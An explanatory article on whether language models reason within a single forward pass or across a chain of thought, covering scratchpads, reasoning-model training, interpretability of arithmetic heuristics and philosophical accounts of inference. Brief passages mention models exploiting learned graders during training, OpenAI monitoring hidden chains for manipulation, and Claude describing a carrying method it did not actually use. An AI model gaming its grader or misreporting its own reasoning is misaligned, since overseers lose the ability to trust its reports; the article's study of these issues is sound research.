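# Chain-of-thought tokens as the locus of reasoning in language models

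## How a language model writes its way to an answer

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that continue text. When a user gives a current model a hard mathematics problem, the model usually writes a long stretch of working, perhaps two pages of equations, false starts and corrections, before it gives a single number as its answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. It reads much like the notes of a person thinking a problem through, which raises the question of whether the model reasoned and, if so, whether the reasoning happened in the text, in the network that produced it, or in both.

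Researchers who examine the network itself find that a single run often relies on a collection of narrow rules of thumb, and some conclude that language models do not reason. Others reply that any reasoning takes place across the many runs that produce the chain of thought, so examining a single run would miss it. Judging that reply requires knowing what a single run does and what it leaves for the next.

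### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. It is trained largely to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. After the words "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer then revises in two steps. First, attention updates the vector at each position with information from the vectors at other positions, weighted by relevance. In a model that generates text, attention uses only earlier positions. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention lets the vector for "it"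 take in information from the vector for "class". Then a feed-forward component transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.

One run from the input through all the layers to those scores is called a forward pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes "billions of computations" for every word, but the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this partly explains why the models of the time did badly at long sums and at predicting what a computer program would output. Users were asking for the whole calculation in one pass, and a model cannot do more computation for a harder problem before it produces an output.

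### The generation loop

A forward pass yields one token, so a language model must run in a loop to write anything longer. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes this loop. Software first converts the prompt into tokens. The network then runs a forward pass, which scores the candidates for the next token. A selection rule picks either the top scorer or a random candidate, with higher scores more likely to be drawn. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and displays it as text. The network runs again on the longer sequence, and the loop repeats until the network produces an end marker or reaches a limit. Two pages of working contain well over a thousand tokens, so they require well over a thousand passes. The whole process, including the passes and the tokens that link them, is called the trajectory.

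Suppose a model has to add 29 + 57, and each digit is one token. If it answers directly, its first token has to be 8, which is right only because the units column produces a carry. One pass must therefore deal with both columns. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models handle such cases with a shortcut, checking one digit ahead for a carry. This works for 29 + 57 but not for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and only the units column determines whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues also found that the shortcut fails when there are more than two numbers to add.

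Nye and colleagues instead trained models to write out the school method, starting from the right-hand column. The first line of working repeats the problem and sets the carry to 0. The second reads "2 + 5 , 6 C: 1": 2 and 5 remain to be added, the answer so far ends in 6, and the carry is 1. The third line, ", 8 6 C: 0", completes the sum. Most of the passes only copy digits or punctuation. Three of them do the arithmetic:

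| Line of working so far | What the next pass has to supply | Token added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 5 , | the last digit of 9 + 7 | 6 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: | whether 9 + 7 exceeds nine | 1 |
| , | 2 + 5 plus the carry on the line above | 8 |

In the pass that produces the 6, attention brings the 9, the 7 and the carry of 0 from the first line to the current position, and the layers turn them into a vector that gives the token 6 a high score. The text does not show how the layers do this. They might perform something like addition or retrieve a memorised fact about 9 and 7.

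Between this pass and the next, the selection rule picks 6, and the software adds it to the sequence and discards the other digits' scores. The software usually caches the vectors from earlier positions for attention to use in later passes, but it could recompute them all from the tokens, so the cache saves time without changing the answer. The upper layers' results can return to the bottom of the stack only as a token. When the model reaches the tens column, the carry is already in the text as a 1, so the pass that writes the 8 only has to do a simple sum.

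Nye and colleagues trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out their working could do the task, while those trained to answer directly failed even at the largest size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, while the models that wrote out their working improved steadily with size.

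### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues called the space for intermediate steps a "scratchpad". In most of their experiments, they wrote out the steps of a method as text and trained the model on examples. With too few examples, the technique reduced accuracy. After training on 374 real Python problems, a model that traced each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for one that answered directly. A large model could also use a scratchpad without this training. With four example problems in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials correctly 20.1% of the time when it wrote out the terms, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly.

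*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used prompting alone, without changing the network, to get models to write out their working in ordinary sentences. The prompt included a handful of worked examples, eight for most of the arithmetic tests. One problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a benchmark of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly.

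The next change was to train models, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI announced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and that accuracy kept rising as o1 spent more time on each problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, publishing both the model and its training recipe. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports one researcher's view that R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's work applying reinforcement learning to language models.

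Some recent models do not let users turn off the chain. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set its reasoning effort to "none", and Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that users cannot switch the chain off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, though a model may skip it when a request is simple. OpenAI's developer guide says the chain can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Both companies hide the raw text. Anthropic's example shows the model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in three divisions, each using the remainder from the one before, but the text the user sees is a summary by a second model. The hidden tokens remain in the sequence that later passes read, but outsiders who want to alter a step and watch the effect need a model they can run themselves, which is one reason R1 is so useful for research.

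### Training on the answer alone

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the network makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome-based reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, in the hope that the model learns the necessary steps along the way.

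The clearest case is R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared every attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much the model may change at once. Every part of an attempt receives the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, or a line that didn't affect the result, that part still receives +1.73. In a wrong attempt with nine sound steps and a mistake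 at the end, the sound steps also receive −0.58.

R1-Zero received a second reward, for format only, when it placed its working between two markers. If all 16 attempts comply, this reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the formula. DeepSeek decided against using a separate neural network to grade the steps, because models in large-scale training tend to learn to exploit such graders.

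During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and came to include checks, second attempts and, rather suddenly, frequent use of the word "wait". Part of the growth in length came from a change DeepSeek made late in training, when it doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

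R1's readable style of reasoning comes partly from training that directly shaped the text of its chain of thought. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational, human-like style, then added a reward for keeping the chain in one language, which slightly reduced performance. A later stage added a safety reward that covered the chain, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary.

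Outcome-based reward can still favour sound steps indirectly, because they lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* supports this with a theoretical argument and with evidence that training improved the models even on a stricter measure that assesses the intermediate steps as well as the answer. But a step can be mathematically sound without having played any part in producing the answer, and the reward does not distinguish such steps from those that did.

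### Three separate questions

Three questions about chains of thought are easily confused: how much computing power a chain adds, whether it causes the answer, and whether it describes how the model reached that answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, distinguishes the power a chain adds from its value as an explanation. The evidence on cause also needs separate treatment.

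Every extra token brings another forward pass, and the added computation might help whatever the token is. Wei and colleagues tested this idea by prompting models to write a row of dots in place of the working. The models did about as well as when they answered directly, so the extra passes alone had not produced the gain from writing out the working. Nobody had trained those models to use dots, though, and Pan and colleagues describe later experiments in which meaningless filler tokens did improve results.

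An answer depends causally on a written step if changing that step, and nothing else, would change the answer. Suppose we replace the carry of 1 in the sum above with a 0 and let the model continue. If it then answers 76, it was using the written carry. If it still answers 86, it got the carry from somewhere else, perhaps from the original digits, which are still in the sequence. The closest Wei and colleagues came to such a test was having the models give the answer before the working, which removed the benefit. This indicates that the working has to come first, but not which steps matter, or whether any single one does. Boman notes that later passes may not use the tokens that earlier ones produced. Millière and Buckner write that when a person does a proof on paper, each line is a key part of the input to the next, but that this is not necessarily so with reasoning models.

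A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in correct answers and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct. This does not establish that the chains were faithful, because every line of a chain can be correct even if the network produced its tokens by a different process, such as writing "carry 1" from a memorised table. OpenAI proposed monitoring o1's hidden chain for signs of manipulation, assuming the chain was "faithful and legible". It did not train the chain to follow company policy or please users, so that such training would not alter what the model wrote there.

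Computing power and causal dependence matter more than faithfulness in determining where the reasoning happens. If the model answers 76 after the carry is altered, the written 1 was part of the computation, even if the words around it poorly describe what happened in the layers.

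## Heuristics inside a single pass, and whether they are beside the point

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did the most to sharpen the dispute over single forward passes with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They investigated whether models calculate with a general algorithm, as children do once they have learned to add in columns, or recall the answers from their training data. They concluded that models do neither, and instead produce each answer by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

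### What the bag contains

The study covered Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. The researchers kept only problems whose answer is a single token, which for Llama 3 means a number up to 1,000. The model therefore had to produce the whole answer in one pass, without writing out any steps.

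To find which parts of the network matter, they used activation patching, which means replacing internal activations in one run with those from another to see their effect. For example, they ran the smaller Llama on "226 − 68 =" but gave one component the output it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component had a part in the calculation. For addition, subtraction and division, the model needed only six attention heads (the units that make up each layer's attention step) to bring the numbers and the operation to the final position. Multiplication took 20. Feed-forward components in the upper half of the network then produced the answer.

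These components consist of neurons that become active when the input matches some pattern. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, which can raise the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. One of them, in layer 24, is most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and many of them raise the score of 158 slightly, so it ends up highest.

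Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by the rule each one follows. Some rules concern a range, as in this example, while others concern a remainder (the first number is even) or a pattern of digits (a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units). A few neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated results. For each neuron and each candidate rule, a program compared a list of the problems that fit the rule with an equally long list of the problems that affected the neuron most. A neuron counted as following a rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

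The researchers then switched neurons off to check that the rules cause the answers. Removing every neuron that followed a given rule cut accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and cut it less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule, because other rules also favoured the correct answer. In a second test, the researchers used each problem's numbers to work out which rules applied, then removed the neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, both at the end of training and at the earlier stages they examined, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method.

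With this bag of heuristics, the smaller Llama answered 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications correctly. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

The result has two limits. People chose the types of rule, so the classification may reflect what people find easy to recognise. All four models can also represent a multi-digit number as one token, whereas column methods need separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that tokenise each digit separately might work differently.

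### Later findings

Anthropic's researchers found a partly similar mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5. Together, the two pathways give 95. The model does not carry a 1, although it described the carrying method when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

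The component for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model uses it to work out from the journal's starting date that the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The rule covers only a single pair of digits, but it is quite general in that it works in many settings.

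Other studies describe mechanisms that look even more like algorithms. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents a number by its position on several circles. Each circle gives the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10, and the module adds the remainders on every circle in parallel. The model also uses this module for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's account, traces the addition to 28 neurons but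 limits its claims to this one model. Goodfire also had to push the activations to many times their natural size to change the answer, and calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. None of the test problems involved carrying, the hard part of column addition.

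These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain remainder after division by 5 counts as a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' classification, but it could also be one part of Goodfire's module. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) keeps the heuristic classification and still finds considerable generality. In three Llama 3 models, a shared set of neurons handles the same calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run repaired the failure in more than 97% of cases. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model.

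The evidence outside arithmetic is also mixed. Pan and colleagues describe models that treat the operations in a problem as if their order didn't matter, and whose accuracy collapses when the premises are shuffled. They also describe a small transformer that finds a path through a tree by working backwards from the goal, one level per layer. So heuristics are common in single passes, but researchers find other methods there too.

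### The sceptical argument and the reply

The argument from these findings to the conclusion that language models do not reason has three premises:

1. Reasoning requires a general procedure, one that works for every problem of a given kind.
2. The mechanisms that researchers find in language models are heuristic.
3. The forward pass is the right place to look for reasoning.

Nikankin and colleagues do not go this far. Philosophers dispute the first premise, and the later findings weaken the second. The reply accepts both for the sake of argument and rejects the third. If reasoning is a process that leads from a problem through intermediate results to a conclusion, it should be assessed over the whole trajectory, and a single pass, which yields one token, is only part of that. Nikankin and colleagues accepted only single-token answers, which excluded any process that spreads over several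 tokens, so their experiments can rule out a general procedure only within a single pass, not across many.

The same choice of unit arises at other scales. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus a "harness", the software that calls it repeatedly, runs tools for it and feeds back the results. If the harness passes a multiplication to a calculator, the combined system can multiply even if the model cannot. Almost anything could count as reasoning if the unit can be enlarged freely, so the reply needs a restriction. The written steps are part of the reasoning only if later passes use them, which has to be tested by experiment.

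Even with the unit settled, a sceptic might say that once we know how the mechanism works, we don't need to talk about reasoning. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments of this kind against attributing mental capacities to language models. They write that such an argument succeeds only if the mechanistic explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation. Neither condition is easy to meet. A neurophysiological account of why someone acted does not obviously rule out a psychological one. And "it's just predicting the next token" fits any output at all, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve.

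The bag of heuristics is a harder case than their examples of matrix multiplication and next-token prediction. It is informative, because Nikankin and colleagues used it to predict on which problems accuracy would fall when they removed particular neurons. It also conflicts with the claim that a single pass carries out a general algorithm for subtraction. But it is compatible with the claim that a series of passes carries out long multiplication, since someone using that method can recall the individual products from memory.

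### 47 × 36, guessed and written out

The product of 47 and 36 is 1,692, outside the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested, but a bag of heuristics that would produce it in one pass is easy to construct. Suppose some neurons favour numbers between 1,600 and 1,800, because the answer must be a little below 50 × 36. Others favour numbers ending in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and others favour multiples of 4 and of 9, because 36 is a multiple of both. Only 1,692 fits all these patterns. Without the neurons for multiples of 9, ten candidates would remain, from 1,612 to 1,792, and the other heuristics could not single out the right one.

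Models do make errors with this kind of structure. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one.

With its working written out, the same problem takes three lines:

47 × 6 = 282

47 × 30 = 1410

282 + 1410 = 1692

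The method is to multiply the first number by each digit of the second, append a zero for each place that digit is to the left of the units, and sum the results. It works for whole numbers of any length. The three lines together carry out long multiplication even though no single pass does. A model could produce each line by recall or by heuristics. It might have memorised that 47 × 6 is 282, or it might combine a rule about size with a rule about last digits. To complete the third line, it needs only the two results above it.

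The written method's advantage grows with the size of the numbers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a bag of heuristics that answers in one pass has to produce the right product for each. The written method needs only the hundred products of single digits and a way to add, however long the numbers are. It does take more steps, and more steps usually mean more errors. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, 2026) measures the load of a problem as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36 and 8 for 40 × 30. This measure accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy, and the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time.

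Models can also learn to do the steps without writing them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that learned multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, a training method that moves the intermediate steps inside the network. The model stores the products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieves them when needed. A model with standard training failed to learn the same task. So whether a single pass contains a general procedure depends on the model and its training, and the reply does not require every model to lack one.

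### How errors add up

A general procedure is of little use if its steps are unreliable. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then *t* steps are all correct with probability *p*ᵗ. For fifty steps, that probability is about 0.61 at 99% accuracy per step and about 0.95 at 99.9%.

Critics often take this formula as a reason to expect long chains to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it also has an encouraging side. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is roughly

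*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

Real models depart from the formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they answered directly, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. One reason is that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later steps fell, and larger models were no less prone to this.

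Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and they could complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

Self-correction can raise or lower a model's chance of getting a long series of steps right. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a check after each step repairs nine errors in ten. The error rate drops to 0.1%, and the chance of getting fifty steps right rises from 0.61 to 0.95. But if the check also spoils one correct step in a hundred, the error rate is about 1.1% and the chance of success is 0.58, lower than with no check.

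A good check relies on something other than the rule that failed. If a model multiplying 47 by 36 got 272 for 47 × 6, its total would be 1,682. Since 36 is a multiple of 9, the digits of the correct answer must add up to a multiple of 9, but the digits of 1,682 add up to 17. A model that ran this test would detect the error even if it had no better way of computing 47 × 6.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models often alternate between exploring and checking, whereas other models spend most of their output carrying out steps. Checking has drawbacks in practice too. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that a non-trivial number of chains reached a correct intermediate answer and then abandoned it for a wrong one.

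### The choice of the next step

So far the multiplication example has assumed that the model writes the right lines. Sinha and colleagues told their models which word to look up at each turn, so their experiment tested only how well models carry out a plan. On an open problem the model has to form the plan itself. The sceptic's powerful objection is that a forward pass also determines what to do next, with the selection rule adding at most a random draw. If passes run on heuristics, then heuristics produce both the answer 282 and the choice to calculate 47 × 6 in the first place. The whole chain might be a series of familiar moves that looks like a procedure on familiar problems but fails on others.

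Studies of earlier models support the objection. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT logic problems built so that a program could check every line of the chain of thought. The models were good at single deductions, but when several valid deductions were available, they did not explore the options systematically. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, found that models relied on superficial cues, such as words shared between a premise and the question, mostly at the start of a chain and less as they neared the answer. This is worrying because a poor choice at the start can send the rest of the chain in the wrong direction.

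One answer is that a process can have properties that its parts lack. The controller of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0 and move left". Each rule covers only one combination of state and symbol, but the right table, applied repeatedly to a long enough tape, can multiply numbers of any length. Two pattern detectors might likewise be enough to direct the written multiplication. One would trigger writing a line when some digit of the second number doesn't have one yet, and the other would trigger adding the lines when every digit has one. The method would be general even though each step depended on a simple cue.

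This shows that a trajectory need not be heuristic just because each pass is, but it does not show that any language model has the right set of rules. A Turing machine multiplies correctly because its table has the right entry for every situation it can encounter. If a model's detectors find the next unused digit in three-digit numbers but not in twelve-digit ones, the model has learned something that only resembles long multiplication.

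### Evidence for general control

The natural test is to give a model problems longer than those in its training, or unfamiliar in some other way, and see whether it still chooses the right steps. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) illustrates why accuracy on familiar problems is not enough. Two methods can both sort the lists a model has seen, while only one works on longer lists.

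Results for written steps are uneven. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), the best scratchpad methods let transformers do arithmetic on numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy falls quickly as the numbers grow. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained models on complete step-by-step solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended heavily on the kind of puzzle and very little on model size.

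In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) assembled over 23 million statements in propositional logic with their proofs, and tested models on statements that needed longer proofs than any in training. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well when the problems were varied and the proofs fairly short. On narrow sets of problems with long proofs, they did worse than models that answered directly. Writing out steps can therefore help a model apply a method beyond its training examples, but the model can also go wrong when the steps run long.

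These experiments trained models on one type of task, so their results may not carry over to large reasoning models with much broader training. *Differentiable Exact Learning* also gives the reply some support. It trained compact controllers to operate on an external workspace from examples of correct actions, and the controllers still worked on problems far longer than those in training. A small learned component can direct a general procedure if it keeps track of its place in the procedure and has enough external workspace.

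Failure on longer problems is harder to interpret than success. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that a model can fail a task even if it has the capacity the task requires. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry", for instance, because it reads tokens and not letters. Errors can also accumulate over many steps. A model with a fully general method and 99% accuracy per step will still fail about 39% of fifty-step problems.

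Researchers would have to score the choice of each step separately from its execution to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Suppose a model multiplies twelve-digit numbers and usually gets the answer wrong. If it writes a line for every digit, shifts each line correctly and makes mistakes only in the sums, it has learned the general method but is weak at arithmetic. If it skips digits or stops early, it has learned something tied to the lengths it had seen, and the sceptic is right about that model even when the unit of analysis is the whole trajectory.

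## What a process must do to count as reasoning

The sceptical argument assumes that reasoning requires a general procedure. Some philosophers who study inference (the move from premises to a conclusion) agree, but others require much more, and at least one requires less. These standards determine what researchers would have to find, in a single pass or across a trajectory, to show that a model reasons.

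### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) gives the most demanding account. Its main example is a person who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, and concludes that the streets are wet. The thought takes little effort but is conscious and voluntary, and Boghossian asks what makes it an inference.

Reasoning requires more than one thought causing another. When a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", this may immediately cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. But he has not inferred the second thought from the first because, according to Boghossian, he does not take the first to support the second. Under what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, to infer is to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

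The condition helps explain why intermediate steps matter. Nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because without going through the proof, no ordinary person can see that the axioms support it. The proof breaks the inference into steps small enough for a person to see that each one follows.

It is hard to say what taking consists of. It can't be a belief about how premises justify conclusions, because a child playing hide-and-seek may lack those concepts and still work out that a friend wouldn't hide behind the tree his own bicycle is leaning on. It also can't be an extra premise stating that the conclusion follows, because the child would then need another inference to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as unanalysable.

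A forward pass is a poor candidate for inference in this sense. Boghossian considers a mechanism that detects the logical form of the premises and automatically produces the conclusion. He accepts that quick, automatic thought may work this way, but says it is not the kind of reasoning he means. A trajectory at least has small, visible steps, but it resembles what the philosopher John Broome calls the "jogging model", in which a person rehearses the premises and automatic processes do the rest. Similarly, a language model writes down two premises, and forward passes produce the conclusion. Boghossian thinks the jogging model also fits only automatic thought. So on his account, a trajectory would qualify only if the language model as a whole took the premises to support the conclusion.

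Other philosophers think he asks too much. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* offers a compromise. It holds that reasoning is more than a chain of causes, but that the extra element may be a feeling that the conclusion follows, similar to the feelings involved in monitoring many mental processes as they unfold. The counterpart in a language model would be an internal signal that tracks whether a step follows and affects what the model writes next.

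### Rules that apply whatever the subject

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a basic kind of inference that needs neither consciousness nor deliberation. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process. When they briefly saw q instead, p became no easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. They seemed to be applying a logical rule without knowing it.

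On this account, a move from one state to another is a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are sentence-like, meaning that they are built from parts in a definite structure. "Bananas are often yellow" has such a structure, but a picture of a banana does not.
2. A logical rule is built into the system, and the two states fit the rule because of their structure.
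3. Nothing else is responsible for the move.

A rule is built into a system if the system moves to the conclusion whenever the premises have the right structure, unless something interferes. The system need not represent the rule anywhere, but the rule must be logical. A routine that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" does not qualify, because its rule is about rain and does not apply to other subjects.

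Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association by how each responds to experience. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. But if a strange experiment has taught someone to associate the American president with the explosion of the sun, being told that the two are unrelated will not remove the association. It fades only if the person repeatedly encounters one without the other.

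Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, drops the requirements of logic and sentence-like structure but keeps the generality. The paper starts from a basic network that labels images. The network has learned a large set of separate responses, such as "train" for some inputs and "cherry" for others, and knowing the right response to one group is almost no help in finding the right response to another. Shea calls such computation content-specific. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A computation is not content-specific if it treats all its inputs according to a common principle, as column addition does with any digits. Shea argues that human thought uses both kinds and that each has its advantages. Content-specific computation, for example, takes a lot of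 training but then produces answers quickly.

The distinction applies to what a network's activation patterns represent, not to the underlying arithmetic. If it applied to the arithmetic, every network would count as reasoning, since they all multiply and add numbers in the same way whatever the subject.

A single pass could satisfy either account. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer trained on programs in which one variable takes its value from a second, which takes its value from a third. Early in training it relied on shallow heuristics, but it later learned to trace the chain of assignments whatever the variables and values were. The evidence from large language models is less clear. These models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

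The rule may be present despite such overrides. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind may have a built-in rule and seldom follow it, if the failures come from interference by another system or from a fault at a lower level. But they also say that a mere belief cannot block a built-in rule. So whether the syllogism circuit can count as a built-in rule depends on whether the model's stored knowledge acts as a separate system or more like a belief. People, too, are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when they believe its conclusion.

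A trajectory already has sentence-like structure, because its written steps are sentences. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wrote about mental representations, so applying their account to a chain of thought assumes that text can be part of the system that thinks. Shea's account doesn't require sentences, but it does require later passes to handle whatever the earlier ones wrote. For example, a pass that adds a carry has to work whether the text contains a 0 or a 1.

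### Inference without logic

In 2019 Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author, proposed a minimum standard for inference, partly so that animals and infants who cannot yet speak could meet it. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain it with his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually avoid giraffes, which can kill with a kick, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges that the situation resembles earlier successful hunts, and acts on that judgement. If the sand is slightly too shallow and she gets kicked, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

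Buckner therefore treats inference as a refined form of association. It requires flexible, context-sensitive judgements of similarity, but not sentences or logical rules. Millière and Buckner write that a language model would meet this standard if general, structure-sensitive procedures guided its internal transitions and it did not merely activate memorised responses. A single pass might well meet it, even by relying on heuristics, which would undermine the first premise of the sceptical argument. The claim that models reason would then not depend on the written steps, although those steps could still be part of the reasoning.

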